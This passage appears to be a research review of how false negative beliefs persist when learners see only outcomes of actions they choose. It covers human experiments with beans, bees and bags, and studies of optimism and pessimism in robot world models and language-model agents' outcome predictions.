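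The proofs assume that the agent has unlimited computing power and that the true world is among its models. Too much pessimism can also be self-defeating. According to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found in 2003 that planning for the worst possible outcome at every step did more harm than good.

The result also depends on what the mentor is willing to do. If the mentor always takes the long route, the robot can match the mentor's performance without anyone going down the ramp, and its false belief about falls can last indefinitely.

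## Experiments with people who learn only from what they choose

In theory, a false belief about an action can last indefinitely if nobody tries the action. Psychologists have tested whether this happens to people by varying only the feedback participants receive. All participants repeatedly decide whether to take or leave an option. One group learns an option's value only if they take it (contingent feedback), while the other learns its value either way (full feedback). Both groups then judge the options without further feedback.

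Experimenters randomly assign people to contingent or full feedback, and both groups face the same payoffs. If people with contingent feedback reject more good options at the end, the reason must be that they didn't see the outcomes of options they rejected. At the fork, full feedback would mean telling the robot after every trip along the long route whether it would have fallen on the ramp.

### Good beans and bad beans

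*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) used this design in a computer game about imaginary beans. The beans varied in shape, from round to oblong, and in their number of speckles. Players gained 10 points from a good bean and lost 10 from a bad one. The researchers placed good and bad beans in separate regions of a 10 × 10 grid of shapes and speckles, so that no simple rule such as "avoid speckles" would work. Players saw 36 beans three times each and then classified beans as good or bad.

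In the first experiment, 88 students received contingent feedback, meaning they learned a bean's value only if they chose it. They correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. This might be because bad outcomes hold people's attention better. The alternative explanation is the hot stove effect, in which players avoid a good bean because they wrongly think it is bad, and so never learn that it is good.

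The second experiment, with 208 students in the analysis, compared contingent and full feedback. Each outcome stayed on the screen for five seconds, so players with full feedback had time to study the bad beans. If attention were the cause, they too should have learned the bad beans better than the good ones. But the gap in learning between good and bad beans was large with contingent feedback and absent with full feedback. The overall correlation between players' judgements and the beans' true values did not differ detectably between the groups, so missing feedback didn't make people worse learners in general. It shifted their mistakes towards rejecting good beans.

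Showing players every outcome corrected their beliefs about familiar beans but did not remove a second bias. When judging new beans, players gave more weight to resemblance to a bad bean than to resemblance to a good one. If a new bean was equally close to a known good bean and a known bad one, they called it bad 57% of the time. Fazio and colleagues found this tendency in both feedback groups, and it remained after they adjusted for how well each player had learned the original beans.

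Encouraging players to try more beans narrowed the gap between good and bad beans but did not eliminate it. In one experiment with 137 students, half the players gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, while the others gained 2 and lost 10. By the switching formula for the fork, a player who cares only about the current bean should accept it unless the chance that it is bad exceeds 83% in the first game or 17% in the second. Players accepted 73% of beans in the first game and 63% in the second.

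### A false warning

Fazio and colleagues also planted a false belief to see what would happen to it. They gave 75 students notes that supposedly came from two earlier players, one offering a tip and the other confirming that it had worked. Some students read that round beans with few speckles were good, and others read that they were bad. The tip was true for some students and false for others, and all of them received contingent feedback.

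Beans of this type came up 15 times. Players who had wrongly heard that these beans were good discovered the truth, and by the fourth encounter they avoided them as often as players who had been correctly warned. Players who had wrongly heard that the beans were bad accepted them less often from the start and continued to accept them at roughly the same rate. In the final test, they were the only group that did poorly on these beans.

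Some of them tried the beans anyway. Among players for whom the beans really were good, the number of times a player accepted them correlated with final accuracy at 0.89. The tip still had some effect after the researchers adjusted for the number of acceptances, so a few players seem to have trusted it whatever happened in the game. In an earlier version of the experiment, a milder tip had no overall effect. About half the players acted on it at first, and only they showed the same lasting error.

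The notes are like a robot's misleading log, since both supply a starting belief from someone else's experience. This experiment had no full-feedback group, so the evidence that missing outcomes caused the error comes mainly from the earlier comparison. However, this experiment shows the process directly, because the false hope and the false warning were equally unfounded at the start, but only the false hope led players to test it.

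### Rules without counterexamples

A false belief can also persist when it is a rule that works fairly well. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that survives extensive experience a learning trap. Their participants decided whether to approach bees that varied in four features, each with two possible values. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one lost 3. A combination of two features identified the dangerous bees. For example, only spotted bees with six legs might be dangerous.

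In a follow-up study, *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) found that fewer than 25% of participants learned the two-feature rule when they got feedback only on what they chose. Most used one feature and avoided, for example, every bee with six legs. Most participants learned the correct rule when they got feedback regardless of their choice.

The original explanation combines missing feedback with selective attention. After a few stings from six-legged bees, a participant starts paying attention to the legs, avoids all six-legged bees, and never discovers that the striped ones are friendly. Of the 16 kinds of bee, 12 are friendly, and this one-feature rule rejects four of those. But every bee the participant accepts is friendly, so the participant sees nothing wrong. The rule is therefore a decoy in Slivkins and colleagues' sense.

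Rich and Gureckis also tried interventions they expected to reduce the problem, but people still fell into the trap. An eye-tracking study, *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps*, found the same kind of error when two features were relevant and one was irrelevant. Many participants relied on a single feature and missed rewards. Willingness to explore seems to protect against this. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better.

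The follow-up study repeated the bee task online with 215 adults, who made 128 choices with feedback and then 32 without. By the final test, full feedback had raised the odds of using the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule about fourfold (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.3). With contingent feedback and mostly friendly bees, 39% of participants followed a one-feature rule at the test, so the trap was common but not inevitable. The criterion for following a rule was strict, requiring at least 30 of the 32 choices to match it.

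### When bad outcomes are frequent

Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that most bees were dangerous and took away 1 point, while the few friendly ones gave 3. Among people with contingent feedback, the reversal raised the odds of using the correct rule at the test about eightfold. A second experiment found that frequent losses still helped when participants knew in advance how common gains and losses were. The researchers attribute the improvement to people paying closer attention and exploring more combinations of features when they lose points.

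The payoff structure suggests another explanation. The table shows what each rule produces in a round of 16 bees.

| Bees | Rule | Bees approached | Points | Losses the participant sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly friendly | One feature | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mostly friendly | Two features | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Mostly dangerous | One feature | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Mostly dangerous | Two features | 4 | 12 | 0 |

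The one-feature rule lowers the score by 4 points a round in both versions. Its only mistakes are avoiding friendly bees when most bees are friendly, and approaching dangerous bees when most are dangerous. Contingent feedback reveals only the second kind of mistake, so some or all of the improvement could come from the feedback itself, without any special effect of losses on attention.

In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) studied a choice between two equally good options. Players drew balls from two bags, each with three balls of a common colour for every ball of a rare one. The computer controlled the first 16 draws, showing players 12 balls from one bag and four from the other, with the same three-to-one ratio of colours from each bag. People tend to associate the option they see more often with the outcome they see more often, so on average the players came to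 believe that the common colour was more likely in the bag they had seen more.

Players then learned which colour mattered for their earnings and made 84 draws of their own. In one experiment, with 300 people, the winning colour added 10 points and the other colour had no effect. In the second experiment, with 301 people, the losing colour took 10 points from a £5 reward that players thought they had earned, and the other colour had no effect. In each experiment, the better outcome came up on 75% of draws for one group and 25% for the other group.

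The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between players' estimates of the common colour's frequency in the two bags. The correct difference is zero.

| Possible outcomes | Better outcome | Difference before free choice | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or nothing | 75% of draws | 10 | 4 |
| Gain or nothing | 25% of draws | 13 | 2 |
| Loss or nothing | 75% of draws | 9 | 7 |
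| Loss or nothing | 25% of draws | 14 | 1 |

Only the group that usually avoided a loss still had a statistically significant false impression at the end. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that these players thought they had avoided losses because of the bag they chose, and so never learned that the other bag was just as safe. Frequent losses led people to revise their beliefs, as in the bee task.

The evidence that missing feedback matters is weaker here because the study had no full-feedback group. Players who usually escaped a loss also drew from the supposedly worse bag on 40% of their turns, or about 34 times on average, so most of them had plenty of evidence about it. The special role of losses is also uncertain, because the researchers ran the two experiments separately and the difference in final bias (7 points with rare losses, 4 with frequent gains) is small enough to be chance.

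### Avoidance with correct beliefs

People can also avoid a rewarding option because they dislike its occasional bad outcome, even if they know exactly how often it occurs. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023) studied this conflict with a task in which participants chose between two options on each of 200 trials. One option was more likely to give a coin than the other, but only that option could also play an unpleasant sound that included a scream. The probabilities changed gradually, and participants had to learn them from the outcomes of their own choices.

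The first sample had 372 people and the replication 627, according to the abstract (the results section gives 369 and 629). In both, people who reported more anxiety during the task chose the risky option slightly less often, especially when the scream was likely. This relationship was weak overall, with a rank correlation of about −0.07 in each sample. People who chose the risky option less often also earned fewer coins on average in both samples.

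To find the cause, the researchers fitted a model that separates learning from preference. It keeps an estimate $p$ of how likely each option is to produce a coin or a scream. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen option moves towards what happened:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \alpha(o - p)$$

where $o$ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Separate sensitivity parameters determine how strongly the estimated chances of a coin and a scream affect the next choice. Yamamori and colleagues found that greater sensitivity to punishment relative to reward explained the link between anxiety and avoidance.

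Suppose the risky option gives a coin on 70% of trials and a scream on 30%, while the safe one gives a coin on 50%. Someone who would give up half a coin to avoid a scream values the risky option at $0.7 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ coins and chooses it. Someone who would give up a whole coin values it at 0.4 and takes the safe option. Both have the same correct beliefs about the odds, like the robot whose owner sets a harsh penalty for falls. Neither expects to choose badly later, unlike the anxious planners that Zorowitz and colleagues modelled.

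Punishment sensitivity can't by itself explain the results of the bean experiment, because both feedback groups faced the same gains and losses but only one learned the good beans less well. But punishment sensitivity and contingent feedback can reinforce each other. When the bean game made losses larger than gains, players tried fewer beans and formed more false negative beliefs. The scream task also gave contingent feedback, so people who disliked the scream collected less evidence about how often it occurred. Its results are correlational because the researchers measured anxiety instead of assigning it. They inferred the sensitivities from a model fitted to people's choices.

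### From people to neural networks

The bean experiment shows that missing feedback alone can preserve false negative beliefs in people. Rich and Gureckis present learning traps as a limit on machines too, and part of their argument carries over, because an outcome that never enters the training data cannot correct a neural network's prediction about it. But how often a network would get trapped depends on how it generalises from the outcomes it does have.

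People in the bee task narrowed their attention to one feature, while a network can receive all four on every trial. If the network's stored data include a few friendly six-legged bees from the first round, further training on them might teach it the correct rule without it approaching any more bees. A network could also generalise worse than people and extend one bad outcome to bees that a person would recognise as different. The experiments do not estimate how strong either tendency would be.

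The amount of data also differs. Bean players saw 108 beans during the game and bee players made 128 choices with feedback, whereas developers can train a world model on large collections of other people's recordings. Those recordings may include the action the agent avoids, which would give it roughly part of what full feedback provides. If they don't, more recordings of other actions help only if the network can infer the missing outcome from them.

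A world model may not even make the initial mistake that people made in the bag experiments. People formed a false impression after seeing nine common balls in 12 draws from one bag and three in four draws from the other. A model that simply learned the observed frequencies would predict a 75% chance of drawing a common ball from either bag, so it would have no false belief to preserve.

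## Experiments on the data mix of learned world models

People who collect demonstrations for robots usually keep only the successes. A world model trained on this data tends to predict success even for actions that fail, which is the opposite of pessimism. Several recent studies measured this optimism and tried to reduce it by changing the training data. Some of the changes went too far, and the models began to predict failure for actions that succeed.

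### Predicting success for actions that fail

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of video world models. These models take a picture of a scene and a proposed action, and generate a video of the result. The researchers altered actions that complete a task, such as picking up an object, so that they should fail. The robot might grip too weakly, let go too early, let the object slip while carrying it, shake on contact, tilt its wrist or overshoot the target. The scene stayed the same, so the model could infer the changed outcome only from the action.

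Their measure of optimism bias is the probability that the video shows a success when the action really fails:

$$\text{OB} = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0)$$

Here $Y$ is the real outcome, $\hat Y$ is the outcome in the video, and 1 means success. Yang and colleagues report $1 - \text{OB}$ as failure preservation. An AI judge assessed each video by majority vote over seven late frames. The benchmark's judges agreed with expert labels on test samples more than 85% of the time.

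Nine of the 12 versions preserved fewer than half of the failures. The two lowest scores, both 12.8%, came from 14-billion-parameter versions of DreamDojo, a robot world model. The highest, 87.2%, came from Wan2.1, a general video generator. But Yang and colleagues had warned in a pilot study against taking Wan2.1's low bias as a sign of reliability, because its videos were often too poor to show a recognisable success.

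Extra training on successful demonstrations from GR-1, a humanoid robot, made the smaller DreamDojo model better at ordinary tasks and worse at predicting failure. Its task-completion score on normal actions rose from 14% to 92%, while failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. Since the demonstrations also taught the model about that robot, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out failures.

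To explain the bias, Yang and colleagues suggest that a model combines a guess based on the scene alone with a correction for the action:

$$P(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \times P_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action})$$

If 95% of the training runs in a scene succeeded, the guess has odds of 19 to 1 in favour of success. A correction of 5 to 1 towards failure leaves odds of 19 to 5, so the model still predicts a 79% chance of success. An equally weak correction would produce pessimism if most of the logged runs had failed. In a scene where 90% of runs failed, a good action with a correction of 5 to 1 towards success would get a predicted chance of success of only 36%.

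MiraBench assumes that the altered actions fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) executed the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 altered runs still succeeded. Even at the strongest setting, only 158 of 336 failed. Their robot, tasks and settings differed from MiraBench's, so the failure rates don't apply to MiraBench. But some of the predicted successes that MiraBench counts as errors may be correct.

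### One action per situation

A model can fit its training data perfectly without learning what a different action would do. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified model $f(x, a)$ that predicts success or failure from a situation $x$ and an action $a$. Suppose the log contains only one action for each situation, $a = \pi(x)$. For any such model, define a second one that ignores the action:

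$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

$h$ makes the same prediction as $f$ on every recorded case, so the two have the same training error, and the log gives no reason to prefer the model that takes the action into account.

The proof applies to failures as much as to successes. Suppose every recorded driver at a junction turned left and fell. A model that predicts a fall for every direction fits this log as well as one that predicts a fall only on the left. A planner using the first model would avoid a good road on the right.

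When the training data contains two actions with different outcomes in the same situation, a model has to use the action to predict both outcomes well. Suppose one action succeeds and the other fails, and the training error on each is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real outcome. A model that ignores the action must give both cases the same probability of success. Its total error is lowest when that probability is 50%, which gives $2\ln 2$, or 1.39. A model that uses the action and gives each real outcome a probability of 88% has a total error of 0.26, so training favours it.

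This problem is separate from the inflated odds of failure that come from storing too many failures, because a log with the right share of failures can still contain only one action per situation. However, Xu and colleagues show only that a model can ignore the action. A neural network may still learn an action's effect from related situations.

### Altered demonstrations with checked outcomes

Xu and colleagues designed a method, CureWM, to supply the missing comparisons. They take a successful demonstration, keep its actions up to a chosen moment, and alter the rest at several levels of severity. They run each altered version in a simulator or on a real robot and record whether it succeeds. They add both the failures and the successes to the training data and continue training the model with its original objective.

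Most tests used Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses a robot's actions and predicts the next images and the value. Its training data for LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, included 300 failed runs among 2,000 records. CureWM added 242 verified failures and 580 successes from the LIBERO-Goal group of tasks. Each failure had a target value of 0, while each success kept the usual target, a final reward of 1 discounted for the steps remaining. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on only the original data for the same number of training steps.

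They measured value optimism as the share of failing actions that received a value above 0.5. A false alarm is a successful action with a value of 0.5 or less. The success–failure gap over $N$ pairs of actions is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[V(x_i, a_i^+) - V(x_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_i^+$ succeeds and $a_i^-$ fails from the same starting point $x_i$. The gap is needed because a model can become less optimistic simply by lowering every value. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the comparison model and the second is for CureWM.

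| Task group | Value optimism | Success–failure gap | False alarms | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 31.0% → 38.0% | 96.4% → 94.8% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 36.3% → 35.0% | 95.6% → 96.2% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 57.4% → 59.4% | 99.0% → 99.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 99.1% → 99.4% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

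On the Goal tasks, the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure rose from 49.5%, about chance, to 74.3%. The improvement partly carried over to the Spatial and Object tasks, even though none of the altered demonstrations came from them.

The 30.2% is the best result of four training runs, which averaged 37.9% and ranged up to 43.0%. Most of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations whose original versions were in the shared training data. The other 53 came from three demonstrations absent from that data, and on these failures CureWM reduced optimism from 28.3% to 11.3%.

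The comparison model's gap was close to zero in all four groups, meaning it valued failed and successful actions about equally. The usual level of its values in each group determined whether its mistakes counted as optimism or false alarms. The model was not optimistic everywhere, since on the Object tasks it was wrong about 54% of the failures and 57% of the successes.

CureWM also reduced optimism on a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. Xu and colleagues tested it with Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video. They counted a prediction as a success if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. The model predicted success for 27 of 30 failing actions with extra training on successful runs alone, compared with 10 with CureWM. Three people also watched videos for 15 of the failing actions. By majority vote, they saw success in eight of the videos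 from the model before repair and in none of those from CureWM.

The raters found no sign that the repaired model had become pessimistic. They judged that all five of its videos of successful actions showed success, compared with three of five before repair, but five videos are too few to be sure. CureWM trained on 145 recorded runs and the comparison model on only 31, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

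### Failures that lower the value of good actions

About 70% of the extra false alarms on the Goal tasks came from one kind of alteration, in which the robot tilted its wrist but still completed the task. On these runs, the comparison model raised a false alarm 35.0% of the time and CureWM 68.4%. CureWM also ranked wrist-tilt runs better, with the chance of ranking a success above a failure rising from 41% to 72%.

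The effect on an agent would depend on how it used the values. An agent that compared two wrist-tilt actions and took the higher-valued one would usually choose better after the repair. But a safety controller that stopped the robot whenever the value fell to 0.5 or below would interrupt nearly twice as many good wrist-tilt runs as before.

The clearest case of pessimism came from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered runs as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the training data, the resulting model gave 10.3% of failures a value above 0.5, compared with 16.9% for CureWM. A developer who tracked only optimism would therefore have preferred the mislabelled data. But the model also gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147, and the gap between successful and failed actions was 0.062.

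On new cases, the same model rated 57.9% of the failures above 0.5, and its gap was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM. The wrong labels therefore lowered its values for the successes it trained on without teaching it to recognise new failures well. An engineer who assumes that every clumsy or unusual run failed makes the same mistake, and can avoid it by checking the outcome.

Real failures can also lower the values of good actions. Xu and colleagues let the released robot policy attempt the Goal tasks 8,000 times and collected 238 failures. They then trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, matching the failures per task, the successful runs and the training length. The table gives average values on new cases.

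| Training data | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With the policy's own failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With failures from altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the values of failing actions by 0.049 and those of successful actions by 0.038. The altered demonstrations lowered the values of failing actions by 0.131 and those of successful actions by only 0.010. The proof about one action per situation may explain this difference. About half of the policy's failures had a recorded success from the same start, but the two runs diverged at the first action, so the model was rarely trained on two different actions at the same later point in a task.

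The test favoured the altered demonstrations because all the failures in the test came from the same kinds of alteration. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The result shows that 140 ordinary failures helped little on this test, not that ordinary failures are useless.

The number of failures in a dataset can also be a poor guide to how often the model trains on them. When Xu and colleagues added 822 repeated records of the original 300 failures, the gap reached only 0.004 and the average value of successful actions barely moved. The odds rule would predict a clear drop if every record were equally likely to be drawn. But the training program sets the shares of demonstrations and successful runs separately, so the copies may hardly have changed how often the model trained on a failure.

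Successful altered runs also seem to help, although the evidence is weaker. Value optimism was 43.4% and 49.0% in two training runs without the 580 successes, compared with 30.2% to 43.0% in four training runs that included them. The ranges are only 0.4 percentage points apart, so training variation could explain part of the difference.

### Low values and a robot that still succeeds

LIBERO-10 seems to be an extreme case of pessimism. The released model gave 99.7% of successful actions a value of 0.5 or less, yet the robot completed 98.0% of its tasks. If the robot had rejected every action with a low value, it could have done almost nothing.

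The robot probably didn't use the predicted values to choose its actions. Cosmos Policy can propose actions directly, and Xu and colleagues describe choosing among several candidates by predicted value as a separate test on other tasks. They don't say outright that the ordinary LIBERO runs didn't use the values, but if that is right, the low predictions could not have made the robot avoid good actions.

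The predictions may also be less pessimistic than they look. The training target for a success falls as the goal gets further away, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the discount applies to each step, the target is below 0.5 for any success at least 69 steps away. LIBERO-10 contains long tasks, so 0.4 could be the correct prediction for an action that eventually succeeds. The predictions are still uninformative, because they ranked successes above failures no more often than chance.

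Even a planner that used such values might behave normally. If an error lowered both routes at the fork by 6 points, the ramp would be worth 1.5 and the long route −2, so the robot would still take the ramp. But if the robot could also stay put for a guaranteed 2 points, it would do that instead. Lowering the values of a group of actions by the same amount makes the agent avoid them only when some alternative, such as stopping or asking for help, keeps its original value.

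Failure data can also reduce a robot's success without making it avoid anything. Xu and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy for 5,000 steps on altered grasping runs in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. The released model had opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts and closed a double door in all 30. After the extra training, those counts fell to 17 and 23. The training data covered neither task. The same network predicts values and produces actions, so it was also learning to copy the actions in the failed runs.

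When the researchers stopped the robot from copying those actions, it opened the drawer 20 times and closed the door 30 times. When they left the copying in place and trained the robot for longer, it opened the drawer 26 times and closed the door 29 times. Someone who saw only the weaker robot could easily mistake its disrupted skill for pessimism.

### Expert, mixed and failed runs

Another set of experiments varied who collected the data instead of altering which outcomes the demonstrations included. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and playing simple arcade games. DreamerV3 is a predecessor of Dreamer 4 and also trains its policy inside a learned world model.

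An "active" agent practised for a million steps and learned from its own experience. A "passive" agent learned from the active agent's complete log from the start but could not add to it. A "tandem" agent received the same training batches as the active agent, in the same order, but started with different random weights. The passive and tandem agents generally performed worse than the active agent.

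In a maze task, the agent had to move a ball from the top-left corner to the bottom right, and only the active agent succeeded. The median square on its final path had 650 visits in the log, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. Small differences in training had led these two agents into places that the log hardly covered, where their models were unreliable.

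The errors that Chen and colleagues found there were optimistic. Offline agents predicted high returns at the start of runs that then earned little. At one point in the maze, the passive agent's model produced a picture of the ball near the goal when the ball was far away.

This check can't detect the kind of pessimism that leads to avoidance. It compares the predicted return of the agent's chosen policy with the return the agent actually gets, so a robot that keeps to the long route would pass no matter how wrong its beliefs about the ramp were.

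To test the mix of skill levels, Chen and colleagues split the active agent's log in half, treating the first half, from when the agent was still learning, as suboptimal data and the second half as expert data. A third dataset of the same size sampled from both halves. Expert data alone gave particularly poor results because it showed little except the usual way of solving each task. Mixing in the less skilled early runs generally helped.

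The maze was an exception because the active agent had solved it before the halfway point, and its later log mostly repeated the same route. The mixed dataset therefore covered less of the maze than the suboptimal one, and the agent trained on it did worse in the second half of training. Mixing skill levels helps if it adds new situations, but a mixed dataset doesn't always do so.

Failed runs can help a world model but worsen a policy that imitates them. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 8,000 failed runs to the data for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The runs used noisy actions and ended with the block in the wrong position. One policy imitated the recorded actions, and another started from imitation and then practised inside a world model trained on the recordings.

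When the training data included failed runs, the imitating policy's success rate fell from 15.1% to 13.6%, while the average for policies trained in the world model rose from 17.3% to 18.5%. The best of these policies rose from 20.5% to 22.5%. An imitator learns to repeat a failed action, but a world model can use the same run to learn what that action leads to. The failed runs also made the model less likely to predict success after noisy actions.

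The changes are small. The imitating policy lost about 11 successes over 750 test attempts, which could be chance. In the world model, the results of different training runs overlapped. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the failed runs also lowered the model's predictions for good actions.

### Collecting data where the model is wrong

Chen and colleagues found that passive agents recovered if they could gather some data of their own. Adding about 10% of new experience at regular intervals was enough to match the active agent, while adding only 1% on a fixed schedule sometimes made training unstable. Another version used less new data by having the agent collect another 2,000 steps whenever the model's error on the agent's latest runs exceeded 1.35 times its error on the log. The new data averaged 5.7% of the original log, ranging from none to 20.3% across the 31 tasks.

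This method corrects optimism much better than pessimism, because the agent collects new data by following its current policy. Like the greedy robot, it therefore seldom visits a place it has wrongly rejected. The improvement on Chen and colleagues' tasks doesn't show that the method would bring a robot back to the ramp.

To collect exploration data, Chen and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching states where several models disagreed about what would happen next. Passive agents trained on the resulting logs generally did better than the active agents that had collected them. For difficult tasks, however, pure exploration produced too many irrelevant runs. Combining the exploration reward with the task reward worked better, but the best weight for exploration varied from 0.5 for a running four-legged robot to 0.9 for a maze.

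Disagreement between models doesn't reveal bias in the log they all learn from. If the owners kept every ramp run that ended in a fall and deleted most of the safe ones, all the models would learn the same inflated risk. Because the models would agree, the agent would get little reward for trying the ramp.

Scoring real prediction errors can avoid this problem. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to find actions in Minecraft whose results a video world model predicted badly. The policy played the real game, and its reward was higher the more the model's predicted video differed from what happened. The world model then trained on a mixture of these runs and recordings of human players. If the robot's world model were confidently wrong about the ramp, this method would give the policy a high reward as soon as it tried the ramp.

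To separate the effect of the search from that of extra training, Güzel and colleagues also gave a model the same amount of training on runs by an ordinary, human-like policy. They tested all the models on 300 recordings from three tasks that the original model had not trained on. The original model had an average error of 0.651 on their measure, compared with 0.645 for the model with ordinary extra runs and 0.629 for the model with the search. On difficult runs found by other searching policies, the errors were 0.826, 0.727 and 0.685, in the same order. About 70% of the improvement on the difficult runs therefore came from ordinary extra training.

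When the penalty for departing from human-like play was weak, the searching policy learned to spin the camera because this made the game hard to predict, and its data became much less useful. A stronger penalty prevented this but also discouraged actions that people rarely take. If human drivers had always avoided the ramp, the same penalty would discourage the policy from trying it.

Güzel and colleagues ran each version of the method only once and measured the accuracy of the videos, not the choices of an agent that planned with the model. Their results support searching for errors as a way to improve predictions, but don't show whether doing so makes an agent less likely to avoid good actions.

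### From the data mix to an avoided action

The data that broadened a model added new situations or showed how different actions changed the outcome in similar situations. Altered demonstrations did this most directly in Xu and colleagues' tests. Exploration and clumsy early runs helped when they reached new places, and the noisy failures in the block-pushing task may have helped for the same reason. False failure labels and the policy's own failures mostly lowered the model's value estimates and did much less to improve its ability to tell good actions from bad.

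None of these five studies traces a change in the data to a falsely low prediction and then to an agent that rejects a good action because of it. Xu and colleagues come closest. They changed the training data, compared the predictions with executed outcomes and then ran the robot. But they report no test in which an agent chose actions using the values from their most pessimistic model, the one with false failure labels. In a separate test, a robot chose among several candidate actions by predicted value, and its success rate showed no statistically established improvement.

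A direct test could train two copies of the model on the same runs, one with the checked outcomes as labels and the other with every altered run labeled a failure. The same planner would use each copy to choose among the same candidate actions or stop. Executing the rejected candidates too would show how many good actions the planner avoided because of the false labels.

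## Language-model agents: predicted outcomes, early failures and refusals

Researchers can often check a language model's prediction of what a command or game move will do by running the command or playing the move. In the clearest recent test of this kind, the models' errors tended to be optimistic, as they did in most of the robot world models.

### Plans that work only inside the model

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets. The orders take effect at once, and a rules engine can compute the true result of any set of them. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on records of human games and prompted two GPT-6 models without extra training.

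An agent then played from 500 starting boards inside each language model, which predicted every new board. Afterwards, the researchers replayed the agent's orders in the real engine against opponents controlled by DipNet, a program that imitates human players. A plan succeeded if the agent held at least as many supply centres after ten phases as it had at the start. The language model was given only the agent's orders in one condition and every player's orders in the other.

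| Model | Orders it saw | Success inside the model | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Agent's only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | All players' | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Agent's only | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | All players' | 18.2% | 34.2% |

The same agent succeeded in 65.0% of games when it planned in the engine itself. When the models were given only the agent's orders, they all greatly overestimated how well its plans would work. Adding the other players' orders removed most or all of this overestimate, so their absence was probably the main cause. Without them, a model can predict a game in which the agent easily holds its territory because nobody attacks it effectively.

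GPT-6-Luna often produced a board that broke the rules or that DipNet couldn't play, and the researchers counted every such game as a failure. Its low score in the last row of the table therefore doesn't mean that it was pessimistic and predicted defeats.

Choosing among several plans made the optimism worse. Ni and colleagues let an agent sample up to 32 sets of orders and pick the one with the best predicted result. When the model received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain rose with the number of candidates but the real gain did not. As with the 20 untested shortcuts, the planner picks the option whose value the model overestimates most. When the model received everyone's orders, a version trained on more data chose among ten candidates almost as well as the engine.

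Missing information about other players could also produce pessimism. If a move works only when an ally supports it, a model that leaves out the ally's help will predict failure. The study did not report results for such moves separately, but it did test changes to the agent's orders that left the next board the same. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B wrongly predicted a different board in 59.6% of these cases when it saw only the agent's orders, and in 29.4% when it saw everyone's. An agent comparing two equally good moves could therefore reject one because the model predicted a difference that didn't exist.

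### Better predictions, and agents that misuse them

Training can make these predictions more accurate. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to predict what an environment returns after an action, such as the output of a terminal command or the next screen of an app. In one experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a model on single predictions, then tested it as an agent.

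The team selected turns from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems, where the agent's reasoning contained an explicit prediction. After training, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the agent's success rate on the benchmark rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The accuracy figures don't show whether the remaining errors are optimistic or pessimistic, and they exclude any wrong predictions the agent may have made without writing them down.

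In one task from the benchmark, accurately predicting failure helped an agent. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as an unknown user. Before training, the agent predicted that changing the mail-routing settings would be enough, and tried variations on this until it ran out of time. After training, it correctly predicted that routing changes alone would fail because the server checks the recipient first, so it edited the list of valid recipients instead.

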